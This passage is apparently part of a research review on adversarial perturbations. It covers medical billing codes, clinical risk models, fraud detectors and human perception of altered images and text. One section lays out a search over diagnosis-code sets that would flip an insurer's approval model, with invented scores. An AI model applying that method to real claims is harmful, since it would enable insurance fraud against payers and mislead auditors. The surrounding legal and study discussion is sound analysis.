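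Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, warn that when members of the public use these models, the models may misread important details in symptoms that patients describe in everyday language. They may also give wrong answers when a question contains a false health claim. A false claim adds content, as the extra diagnosis did, whereas everyday language changes only the wording.

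Typing errors, capitals and stray spaces now look like the least worrying changes, at least for larger models and questions with a clear answer. Tone still matters when a model has to decide how urgently someone needs care, and replacing a familiar drug name with an unfamiliar one may matter too. The largest effects come from changes that imply something about how ill the patient is, such as an alarmed tone or a reassuring relative. These are also the changes where it is hardest to be sure that a doctor's judgement would stay the same. None of these studies searched for the most damaging wording, so even the most stable results may not hold against someone who does.

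## Changed reimbursement codes

A biller can change what a payer's software decides without touching the doctor's note. In the United States, a claim for an ordinary visit usually goes through these steps:

1. The doctor examines the patient and writes a note.
2. A coder, or coding software, turns the note into codes. ICD codes record why the patient needed care, and procedure codes record what the doctor did.
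3. The doctor's office sends the codes to the payer as a claim, usually without the note.
4. The payer's software checks whether the patient is insured, whether the diagnoses justify the procedures and whether the claim looks fraudulent.
5. The software approves the claim, denies it or passes it to a person, who may ask for the note.

The misspellings that misled Raja and Tuwani's network interfere with step 2. A biller who changes the codes before sending them interferes with step 3, so the payer sees only the changed version.

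A lot of money depends on these codes. Finlayson and colleagues remarked in 2018 that most of the data in electronic health records exists to justify payments. For an office visit, the procedure code largely sets the price, and the diagnosis codes help the payer decide whether to pay it. For a hospital stay, Medicare, the public programme for older people, usually pays a fixed sum that depends heavily on the diagnoses.

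### The metabolic-syndrome claim

Metabolic syndrome is a group of risk factors for heart disease that occur together in one person, such as obesity, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. In the *Science* article's example, replacing the code for the syndrome with codes for its component conditions turns a denial into an approval. The table compares the article's labels with the official *ICD-9-CM Tabular List of Diseases*.

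| Code | Label in the article | Official meaning | Denied claim | Approved claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277.7 | Metabolic syndrome | Dysmetabolic syndrome X (the same condition) | Yes | No |
| 429.9 | Heart disease, unspecified | The same | Yes | Yes |
| 278.00 | Obesity, unspecified | The same | Yes | Yes |
| 401.0 | Benign essential hypertension | Malignant essential hypertension | No | Yes |
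| 272.0 | Hypercholesterolemia | Pure hypercholesterolemia | No | Yes |
| 272.2 | Hyperglyceridemia | Mixed hyperlipidemia | No | Yes |

The two outcomes are illustrative, as Finlayson and colleagues did not submit either claim or test any payer's model. They based the example on billing advice that they attribute to the website of the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists. The advice was to avoid billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because payers were likely to refuse, and to bill for the component diseases instead. They cite a 2005 article in *Diabetes Care* by Reynolds, Muntner and Fonseca, so the advice was about 14 years old when they used it. The codes were also out of date. According to *2013 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 277.7*, care given from October 2015 onwards needs ICD-10 codes, and metabolic syndrome became E88.81.

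Payers may not have behaved so consistently even in 2005. In Endocrinology Coding Alert's *Report Metabolic Syndrome, But With Caution* (2004), a coder at a Georgia practice recalled that insurers had been slow to accept 277.7 when it was new, but by 2004 she was reporting it about 25 times a month without difficulty. An endocrinologist in the same article warned that most payers would not pay a claim with obesity as the main diagnosis. The obesity code may therefore have been the real obstacle for some patients, and the altered claim in the example still contains it.

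Two of the labels are wrong. Code 401.0 means malignant hypertension, a dangerous form of high blood pressure that can quickly damage organs, so a biller who copied the example would report an emergency that the patient didn't have. Benign hypertension is 401.1. Code 272.2 means that both cholesterol and triglycerides are high, while 272.1 is for high triglycerides alone. A patient with both problems needs only 272.2, so the corrected claim replaces 277.7 with 401.1 and 272.2, which takes three flips instead of four. The article's main text also gives the syndrome's code as 277.77, which isn't in the official list.

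These slips don't undermine the article's argument, but they show how easily a plausible set of codes can be false. The official list also has an instruction under 277.7 to add codes for related conditions such as obesity. A coder who followed it would produce the combination that the Endocrine Society warned against.

### Fixed rules can do the same

A payer doesn't need machine learning to treat the two claims differently. For 23 groups of laboratory tests, Medicare sorted every ICD-9 code into one of three lists: covered, not covered, and not supporting medical necessity, as CMS's *Lab NCDs* explains. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.)

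The January 2011 edition of CMS's *Medicare National Coverage Determinations (NCD) Coding Policy Manual and Change Report* lists the diagnosis codes covered for blood glucose tests. The list includes 272.0 to 272.4, the disorders of blood fats, but not 277.7, 278.00, 429.9 or any code for essential hypertension. If both claims in the example were for a glucose test, the first would contain no covered diagnosis and the second would contain two, both disorders of blood fats.

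According to the written policy that accompanies the list, glucose tests are often necessary for patients with "insulin resistance syndrome", another name for metabolic syndrome. A person who read the policy would probably accept the first claim too, while software that only compared codes with the list would reject it.

A punctuation error once had a similar effect. In a 2001 rule, CMS meant to cover cholesterol and other lipid tests for patients with any form of essential hypertension. The rule left out code 401.1, benign hypertension, because it had a comma between 401.0 and 401.9 instead of a dash, as Part B Insider's *CMS Expands Coverage for Lung Surgery* explains. Laboratories had claims for patients with that diagnosis denied, according to Pathology/Lab Coding Alert, and CMS took two years to correct the rule.

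A biller could have turned a denial into an approval by changing the last digit of a code. Changing 401.1 to 401.9, "unspecified", would have made the claim vaguer but still true, while changing it to 401.0 would have made the claim false. Each change takes two flips, so both use the same amount of the perturbation budget.

### Searching over sets of codes

The *Science* article suggests that adversarial methods could automate the discovery of code combinations that payers accept or pay more for. Let C be the set of codes on the original claim, C′ the set on the altered claim, and R the set of all codes that the patient's record supports. If F(C′) is the probability that the payer's model approves the altered claim, the attacker looks for the C′ that maximizes

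F(C′), subject to C′ ⊆ R and |C △ C′| ≤ k.

The first condition, C′ ⊆ R, keeps every code on the claim defensible. In the second, C △ C′ is the set of codes that appear on only one of the two claims, so its size is the number of flips. The perturbation budget is k.

If the record supports 20 codes, a biller could send about a million (2²⁰) sets of codes, but only 6,196 are within four changes of the original. A computer with a copy of the payer's model could score all 6,196. For longer records, a greedy search takes less computation. It tries changing each code on its own, keeps the best change and repeats.

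Suppose the record supports the three codes on the original claim and the two corrected ones, 401.1 and 272.2. The payer's model approves any claim that scores at least 0.50. The scores below are invented.

| Change tried | Invented score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Drop 429.9 (heart disease) | 0.24 |
| Add 401.1 (benign hypertension) | 0.34 |
| Drop 278.00 (obesity) | 0.39 |
| Add 272.2 (mixed hyperlipidemia) | 0.41 |
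| Drop 277.7 (metabolic syndrome) | 0.43 |
| Drop 277.7 and 429.9 | 0.37 |
| Drop 277.7 and 278.00 | 0.45 |
| Drop 277.7, add 401.1 | 0.48 |
| Drop 277.7, add 272.2 | 0.57 |

Dropping the syndrome raises the score most, so the search keeps that change. Adding 272.2 then takes the claim past the threshold, and the search stops. Every code on the new claim is true, but the claim no longer shows that the patient has high blood pressure, because the payer's model would approve it without that code.

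A greedy search can miss the best combination of changes, but it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain when changes have diminishing returns. This condition, known as submodularity, means that a change helps less when the attacker has already made others. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that, under simplifying assumptions, the condition holds for some neural networks that classify text.

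Billing rules can break that condition. In ICD-9, for example, the code for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, is valid only alongside a code for diabetic retinopathy. Suppose a payer's model approves a claim with both codes, but adding either one alone brings the claim no closer to approval. A greedy search, which adds one code at a time, may then never find the pair.

The harder problem for an outsider is getting access to F. A provider normally learns only whether the payer approved a claim, often days or weeks later. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson reports that most clinicians he spoke to felt they got no formal feedback and could see no pattern in their denials. But a large hospital has thousands of past claims with known outcomes, and could train a surrogate model on them to attempt a transfer attack. Nobody appears to have published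 a test of this against a real payer.

### Experiments on coded records

The most detailed results come from models that predict illness, not payment. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked four models that estimate how soon a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They used the records of 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of about 66 diagnosis and drug codes each. The attack needs only the model's predictions and works as follows:

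1. For each code in a patient's record, measure how much the prediction changes when the attack removes the code or adds a related one.
2. Give each change a score, h = ΔF · e^(λS). Here ΔF is the change in the prediction, S is the similarity between the original and altered records, and λ sets how much similarity matters.
3. Try the changes in order of their scores, with replacement as an alternative to removal. Keep each one that moves the prediction in the desired direction.
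4. Stop when the prediction reaches its target or S would fall below 0.90.

A related code has to belong to the same ICD or drug category as the original and often occur with it in real records. Sharing a category is not enough because some neighbouring codes exclude each other. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes are next to each other in the ICD, but almost no patient has both.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured each model by its concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that it ranks correctly by urgency. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 3,549 patients when the attack could alter every record.

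| Model | No attack | Randomly chosen changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

A score of 0.06 is much worse than guessing, because the attack almost reversed the order. It altered every record, using the patients' true outcomes to decide which predictions to raise and which to lower. Someone who wanted to move a single patient up the list would change the index far less.

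It is also doubtful that human judgement stayed the same. The most commonly added diagnosis was a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. The paper notes that people who have had a heart attack are about 2.6 times as likely to develop acute kidney injury. A doctor who saw a heart attack in the record would therefore expect a higher risk, and a model would be right to predict one. The limit of 0.90 did not prevent this because S comes from another neural network, not from doctors.

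*MedAttacker* (2021) describes a similar black-box attack on models that predict health risks from ICD-9 codes. The attack only substitutes codes, treating an addition or deletion as a substitution involving a blank. It first chooses which code to replace, taking into account when each visit took place, and then chooses the replacement.

A few experiments come closer to the problem payers face. *Sequence embeddings help to identify fraudulent cases in healthcare insurance* (2019) tested a fraud detector that uses the treatment codes on insurance claims. Adding a random treatment made the detector slightly worse, while a malicious change made it significantly worse. Random pixel noise and typing errors also tend to harm models less than malicious changes do. The paper's own neural networks were robust only "to some extent".

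In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) included medical fraud data in their tests of two attacks on models that read sequences of codes. One attack tries random changes. The other replaces the model with a smooth approximation so that the attacker can follow a gradient. Both produced sequences that stayed close to the originals but fooled the models. In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, to make subtle changes to real insurance records. They conclude that such changes could get past fraud detectors, which lack standard defences.

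Fraud detection fits the definition of an adversarial perturbation better than the metabolic-syndrome claim does. If a clinic bills for an operation that never took place and adds a harmless-looking treatment to hide it, an investigator who knows the facts will call the claim fraudulent with or without the added treatment. Dalvi's spammer used the same method when adding innocent words to a junk message. None of these experiments appears to have attacked a system that was deciding real claims.

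### What has to stay the same

In the metabolic-syndrome example, the patient's illnesses are the same on both claims. That isn't enough to satisfy the third condition, because the payer's model outputs a decision to pay, not a diagnosis. The relevant human judgement is therefore whether the payer should pay.

Whether the biller fooled the model depends on the payer's policy. If the policy covers the service for anyone with high cholesterol, a reviewer who knows the patient would approve both claims. The original denial was a mistake, and the biller corrected it by changing the codes. If the policy excludes the service for people with metabolic syndrome, the same reviewer would deny both claims, and the biller fooled the model. The *Science* article doesn't name the service or the policy, so readers can't tell which case applies.

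An auditor might object to the altered claim even if every code on it is true. Official American guidelines direct coders to report all documented conditions that exist at the time of a visit and affect the patient's care. Leaving out 277.7 seems to conflict with this if the doctor was treating the syndrome. Endocrinology Coding Alert advised listing 277.7 as the main diagnosis in such cases and adding the related conditions. If the doctor was treating only the high triglycerides, it advised listing those first, since specific codes give the payer the most detail.

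The biller can reply that the component codes describe the patient more precisely than the syndrome's code, 277.7. That is a reasonable argument for adding the component codes but a weaker one for removing 277.7, since a claim could list them all. The biller removes 277.7 because the payer's software is less likely to approve a claim that includes it. There seems to be no study in which auditors see both versions of a claim and say whether they would pay.

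### Recoding, upcoding and fraud

Replacing a code with one that fits the record better is ordinary correction, even if it raises the payment. For example, a coder who entered 401.9 (unspecified hypertension) can honestly change it to 401.1 if the doctor documented benign hypertension. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service or diagnosis than the true one, such as charging for a long visit after a short one. Finlayson and colleagues call the practice rampant and cite evidence that some doctors exaggerate the length of anaesthesia. In their 2018 paper, they also report that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. That pattern justifies an audit but doesn't prove upcoding, since some specialists see mostly complicated cases.

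Upcoding becomes fraud when somebody does it knowingly. The two main federal laws against it are the False Claims Act and the health care fraud statute. The False Claims Act applies to claims for government money, including Medicare payments. It covers people who know that a claim is false and those who deliberately avoid finding out or recklessly disregard the truth. They can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of at least $14,308 per claim (as of 2025). The health care fraud statute is a criminal law that also protects private insurers. It carries a prison sentence of up to ten years, or longer if a patient is seriously hurt.

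Even a small chance of the penalty can outweigh an attacker's gain from upcoding. Suppose an honest claim pays $100 and has a 90% chance of approval, while an upcoded version pays $160 and has a 70% chance. The expected payments are $90 and $112, so a search that maximized expected payment would select the upcoded claim. But a 1% chance of a $14,308 penalty adds an expected cost of $143, far more than the $22 gained. The amounts and probabilities are invented, except for the penalty amount, and the government does not pursue every false claim it finds.

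Two Supreme Court decisions bear on the less obvious cases. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Court held that a claim can be false because of what it leaves out, if the omission makes its specific statements misleading half-truths and matters to the decision to pay. The missing syndrome code clearly matters to a payer that denies claims containing it, but it is much less clear that a list of true diagnoses misleads anyone.

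In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the False Claims Act's knowledge requirement depends on what the person submitting the claim believed. A biller who thinks a code is false cannot escape liability by later arguing that a reasonable person might have accepted it. A search limited to defensible codes may therefore still produce an illegal claim. Records of the search could also help prosecutors show what the biller knew.

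Providers have a fair complaint about the reimbursement system, because several codes may fit one condition and a claim can be denied over something as trivial as a misplaced comma. Finlayson cites research in which a considerable share of doctors thought manipulating claims was necessary for good care. The *Science* article acknowledges that the advice on metabolic syndrome may have helped patients get treatment they needed.

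Payers have a reasonable case too. They pay with other people's premiums or taxes, and they usually see only the codes. Finlayson and colleagues cite one estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. If providers choose codes for their effect on the software, the codes become a less reliable record of patients' illnesses, even when each code is true. But payers also save money by denying valid claims, so a denial is not good evidence that a claim was improper.

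### AI on both sides of the claim

In 2019 most hospitals still relied on large teams of human billers, and billing could cost up to $99,000 per doctor per year, according to the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Finlayson knew of providers that were already investing in software to optimize their claims. Insurers were using machine learning to make initial decisions on claims and had begun to apply it to doctors' notes. Language models now do some of the coding, as in Oracle Health's system for billing doctors' visits.

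Medicare has expanded its own use of AI. In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible Medicare Advantage contract each year, using software to flag diagnoses that the medical records don't support. It also planned to increase its human coders from 40 to about 2,000. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, and the government pays them more for sicker patients, so they gain from adding diagnoses. But these insurers also check the claims that doctors send them.

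In January 2026 CMS began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A licensed clinician has to confirm any refusal. CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save, so critics worry that they will refuse too many treatments. The trial also gives providers a stronger reason to learn which codes and phrases get approval.

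No one has publicly documented deliberate adversarial coding, in the sense of a computed search against a payer's model. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues instead found billers trying combinations of codes until one worked. Finlayson argues that this already counts as an attack on the insurers' models, though a technically boring one. Under the definition used for images, it counts only if the payer was right to deny the first version of the claim.

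An auditor who examined one claim at a time would probably miss a computed search, because each claim could match its patient's record. A change across many claims would be easier to detect. If a hospital's coding shifted soon after a payer updated its software, but the hospital's patients and treatments stayed the same, investigators would have reason to ask how the hospital chose its codes.

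## Whether people really judge the altered inputs the same

All the cases so far assume that people would judge the altered input as they judged the original. Researchers have tested this assumption for photographs, handwritten digits and short texts, but they have not all tested the same claim. There are three:

- People cannot see the change.
- People may see the change but still give the same answer.
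- The change has no influence on people at all.

The definition of an adversarial perturbation requires only that people give the same answer.

### Noticing the change

Some attacks are much easier to see than others. *IAP* (2025) tested two kinds of adversarial patch on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants saw pairs of pictures, one altered and one not, and said whether the left, the right, both or neither had been altered. They identified the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs with an older kind of patch, but in only 4.2% with a new kind designed to blend in.

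Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks on chat models, all with a budget of 16 steps out of 255. They gave ten people 40 altered pictures, told them that exactly half were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the pictures from the most visible attack and about 30% of those from Zhao and colleagues' own. Because all the pictures were altered and people had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but don't show how often people would notice them.

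### Giving the same answer

An early test of whether people give the same answer used handwritten digits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, switched pixels to full intensity, a pair at a time, until a network output a chosen wrong digit. This worked 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. The team then asked 349 people recruited online whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one.

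In a study by Papernot and colleagues, people correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to about 14% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more. The error rate more than doubled between the first two groups, from 4.7% to 10%, though Papernot and colleagues describe 90% as only slightly less accurate. They also conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but their questions did not test that, and stray specks at full intensity are easy to see.

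### Influence on a quick glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether noise computed to fool networks also affects people's judgement. They computed the noise on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The noise was fairly strong, at 32 steps out of 255.

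In one experiment, 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify each picture. Some cat pictures had added noise meant to make them look like dogs. Others had the same noise upside down, which is just as strong but no longer fits the picture. People made more mistakes when the noise was the right way up.

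In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a person might see an aeroplane with noise computed for "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target more than half the time. The noise therefore did more than make the pictures harder to recognize, since that alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

Elsayed and colleagues say that viewers with unlimited time generally still recognize the original object. Whether people judge an altered image the same as the original therefore depends on how long they look, which matters for a driver who only glances at a sign.

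### Influence without a time limit

In a later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), much of the same team first repeated the cat-and-dog task with the same strong noise but no time limit. Most answers stayed the same, but people chose the wrong animal in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the noise was upside down.

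The main experiments used weaker noise, from 2 to 16 steps, and a different question. People saw two copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Each version of the experiment rules out an explanation that another leaves open:

1. In one, 389 people saw two copies of a cat, one altered to make networks more confident of "cat" and the other to make them less confident. They tended to pick the first as more cat-like, but the attack might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
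2. In another, 396 people compared a picture altered towards a wrong category with a copy carrying the mirror image of the same noise. The strength of the noise was equal, but it might have been more visible in one copy.
3. In a third, 389 people saw, for instance, an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". Some of the time they had to pick the more cat-like picture, and at other times the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

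In all three, people chose the answer the attack was designed to produce slightly more often than chance, and the effect grew as the noise got stronger. With the weakest noise in the omelette experiment, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that the attackers had not used to compute the noise chose it 85.3% of the time. Adversarial noise therefore does influence people, though only slightly.

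### Why a slight bias doesn't change the answer

People made few errors when they only had to name what they saw in the same pictures, even at 16 steps. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between the two copies, since neither looked anything like a cat.

These results are compatible because the omelette is equally visible in both copies, so even a very weak hint of a cat can determine which one people choose. When people name a single picture, the hint would have to outweigh the omelette itself to change their answer.

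A simple model shows the difference in scale. Suppose a viewer's impression of how well each label fits varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. If the attack raises the average impression of "cat" in one copy by d, the viewer picks that copy as the more cat-like with probability

Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 is there because both impressions vary. A rate of 52% corresponds to d ≈ 0.07.

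Now suppose the viewer names one picture, and "omelette" fits better than "cat" by 5 on average. "Cat" comes out ahead about 2.0 times in 10,000 without the attack and about 2.5 times with it. The figure of 5 is invented, but any large gap gives a similar result. The same attack that moves a forced choice by two percentage points therefore has practically no effect on naming.

### Guessing the machine's answer

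Some altered pictures contain hints that people can use to guess how a machine classified them. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In one, they showed 100 of Papernot and colleagues' altered digits and asked which digit, other than the original, the machine had identified. They report that 89% of participants guessed better than chance.

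Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this percentage overstates the agreement, because it counts everyone who beat chance by any margin. On average, participants matched the machine on 16% of the digits, while random guessing would give 11%. For three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces, like the turtle that a network classified as a rifle, participants chose between two options and matched the machine 60% of the time on average. In an experiment with 48 options, about 90% of participants beat chance, but nobody agreed with the machine on even half the pictures. By the same count, 45% of participants would have "agreed" with the machine if they had been blindfolded.

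Dujmović and colleagues also found that how often people agreed with a network depended on the wrong options they were offered. The study used ten abstract patterns that the network confidently labelled as objects. For example, it labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three options were random. The rate fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, when all the options suited the pattern, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve. People were probably ruling out options by colour and shape. These patterns had no original object in them, so the result is less informative about altered photographs.

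Even strong agreement with the machine would not show that people misread the digits, because the instructions told them to set aside the digit they saw. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier's output cannot show that difference, because it is only the label that fits best.

### When people change their answer too

Keeping an alteration within a standard size limit doesn't guarantee that people will judge the input the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training to build the most robust classifier of its time for the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. The classifier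 mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures.

Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. The other 61% no longer showed any clear object.

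The exact share is uncertain. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the pictures, and they also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some pictures were hard to recognize from the start. The classifier got 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, so about 630 of the 2,629 needed no attack.

The robust classifier probably explains much of the result. Noise that means nothing to people can fool an ordinary network, but a robust one ignores most such noise, so an attack has to make the image resemble the wrong category. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar observation for another robust system, also at 8 steps. Both the model and human viewers mistook an altered house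 for a road and an altered sea for a mountain.

### Swapped words

People reading altered text change their answers more often than people viewing images with faint noise. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks that replace words in reviews of films and services. The inventors of these attacks had used at most six human judges each, and some had used none. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people. In the main part of the study, each person read five altered and five original texts of up to 50 words, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

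| Attack | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Across all nine attacks, people labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class from the original. That overstates the effect of the attacks, because people also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. The 55.4% accuracy for BAE and CLARE, though, is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

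The altered texts that make people most suspicious aren't necessarily the ones they label differently. TextFooler made people suspicious of most texts but rarely changed their answers, while BAE made them less suspicious but often led them to a different answer. Like BERT-ATTACK, BAE takes its replacements from BERT, which can suggest a word's opposite because it often fits the sentence just as well.

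In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed online workers a short passage before and after a word swap, highlighted the changed word, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47, PWWS's 2.70, BERT-ATTACK's 2.55 and BAE's 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

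Most attacks swap several words. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is. If a single swap is valid with probability p, and a share qᵢ of the attacks change i words, the share of valid attacks is

q₁p + q₂p² + q₃p³ + …

With p = 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. Averaged over the number of words the attacks actually changed, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid. This is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning.

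Replacing "dull" with "dreadful" changes the meaning of a film review but leaves it negative, so that figure doesn't mean that people would change their answer in 96% of cases. For a program that assigns ICD codes, though, it is right to ask whether the meaning stayed the same, because a slight change in meaning can call for a different code.

### Reviews altered by people

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could make better word swaps than software. They gave 43 online workers a total of 170 film reviews. The workers replaced single words while watching how a classifier's output changed, and were asked to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Other people then rated how positive each altered review was, and the researchers compared the average rating with the original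 label.

The last column of the table multiplies the first two, giving the share of all attempts that fooled the classifier and kept the original sentiment.

| Who or what chose the words | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept the sentiment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

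When the workers failed to fool the classifier, 90% of their reviews kept the original sentiment, compared with 58% when they succeeded. So in many of the "successes", the workers had changed the review's sentiment and the classifier's new label was correct. But they needed far fewer attempts than the software, averaging 10.9 queries per success.

The share of BAE's altered texts that kept their label was 82% in Mozes and colleagues' test but 55.4% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text, which cancels out some careless answers. Their reviews may also have been longer, and reviewers usually express their opinion more than once in a long review, so a few word swaps are less likely to reverse it.

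Recent attacks still have this problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to fool misinformation classifiers. Human judges found that 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense, although the automatic scores were much better. This was the worst result in that round. Nearly all the texts the judges read had been altered to fool an adversarially trained model, so the attack may have needed larger changes to succeed, as with Bartoldson and colleagues' pictures.

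### Correcting published success rates

A published success rate usually counts every wrong output, even when people no longer agree with the original label. Multiplying the rate by the share of successful examples that people still give the original label corrects for this, as in the last column of the table above. The correction is small for TextFooler on film reviews and large for BAE.

Whether people judge altered pictures the same depends on which classifier the attack targets. People rarely misnamed photographs with noise of up to 16 steps computed on ordinary networks, so error rates for such attacks probably need little correction. For Bartoldson and colleagues' robust classifier, leaving out the 727 invalid pictures lowers the error rate from 26.3% to 20.5%, so ignoring human judgement makes the best defences look worse than they are.

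Many researchers use software to check whether meaning is preserved. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text, uses a similarity score and acknowledges that human judges still need to confirm the result. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o for much of its assessment of the altered texts' quality. But a model may be a poor substitute for people. On Bartoldson and colleagues' 2,629 pictures, GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time, while the three people averaged about 64%. Checking with GPT-4 alone would have rejected many pictures that people could still recognize.

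### How to run a sound test

A test of the third condition should ask people the same question that the model answers. The existing studies suggest how to set it up:

1. Take a random sample of the successful adversarial examples, not the most convincing ones. Add the originals, and copies with an equally large change that nobody computed to fool a model, such as upside-down noise.
2. Show each person only one version of any input, and mix the versions so that nobody can tell which kind comes next. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of altered images, mixes real and altered pictures in this way.
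3. Offer the model's categories and a button for "cannot tell". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes one because people who must choose a category will sometimes guess correctly.
4. Set the rules for excluding careless participants in advance. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a study of ambiguous digits, 154 of 400 participants failed such checks.
5. Get several answers for each input and compare how they are spread. If 90% of people call the original a cat but only 60% say so after the change, the majority answer is the same but human judgement has shifted.
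6. Ask whether the input looks altered only at the end, since the question makes people suspicious.

The test also has to be large. If people misread 5% of the originals, researchers need about 2,200 independent answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Four of the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' table showed no significant difference from the originals, but a smaller test can easily miss a difference of a few points.

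Online workers can judge a film review or a stop sign, but judging medical inputs requires experts. Medical experts do not seem to have judged inputs produced by an attacker's search in any published test. In MedPerturb, for example, clinicians answered questions about messages that researchers had reworded by fixed rules.

To test the altered mole photographs, one group of dermatologists would classify the originals as benign or malignant, and another group would classify the altered versions. Some photographs should appear twice, because a dermatologist may classify the same borderline mole differently on another day. Without these repeats, ordinary inconsistency would look like an effect of the noise.

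For clinical notes, the right experts to judge the altered text depend on what the program does. Clinicians would rate the patient's opioid risk from the whole note, while professional coders would assign the ICD codes. For insurance claims, auditors would decide whether to pay, and they would need the codes, the patient's record and the payer's written policy.

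## Why models react to changes people ignore, and what defences achieve

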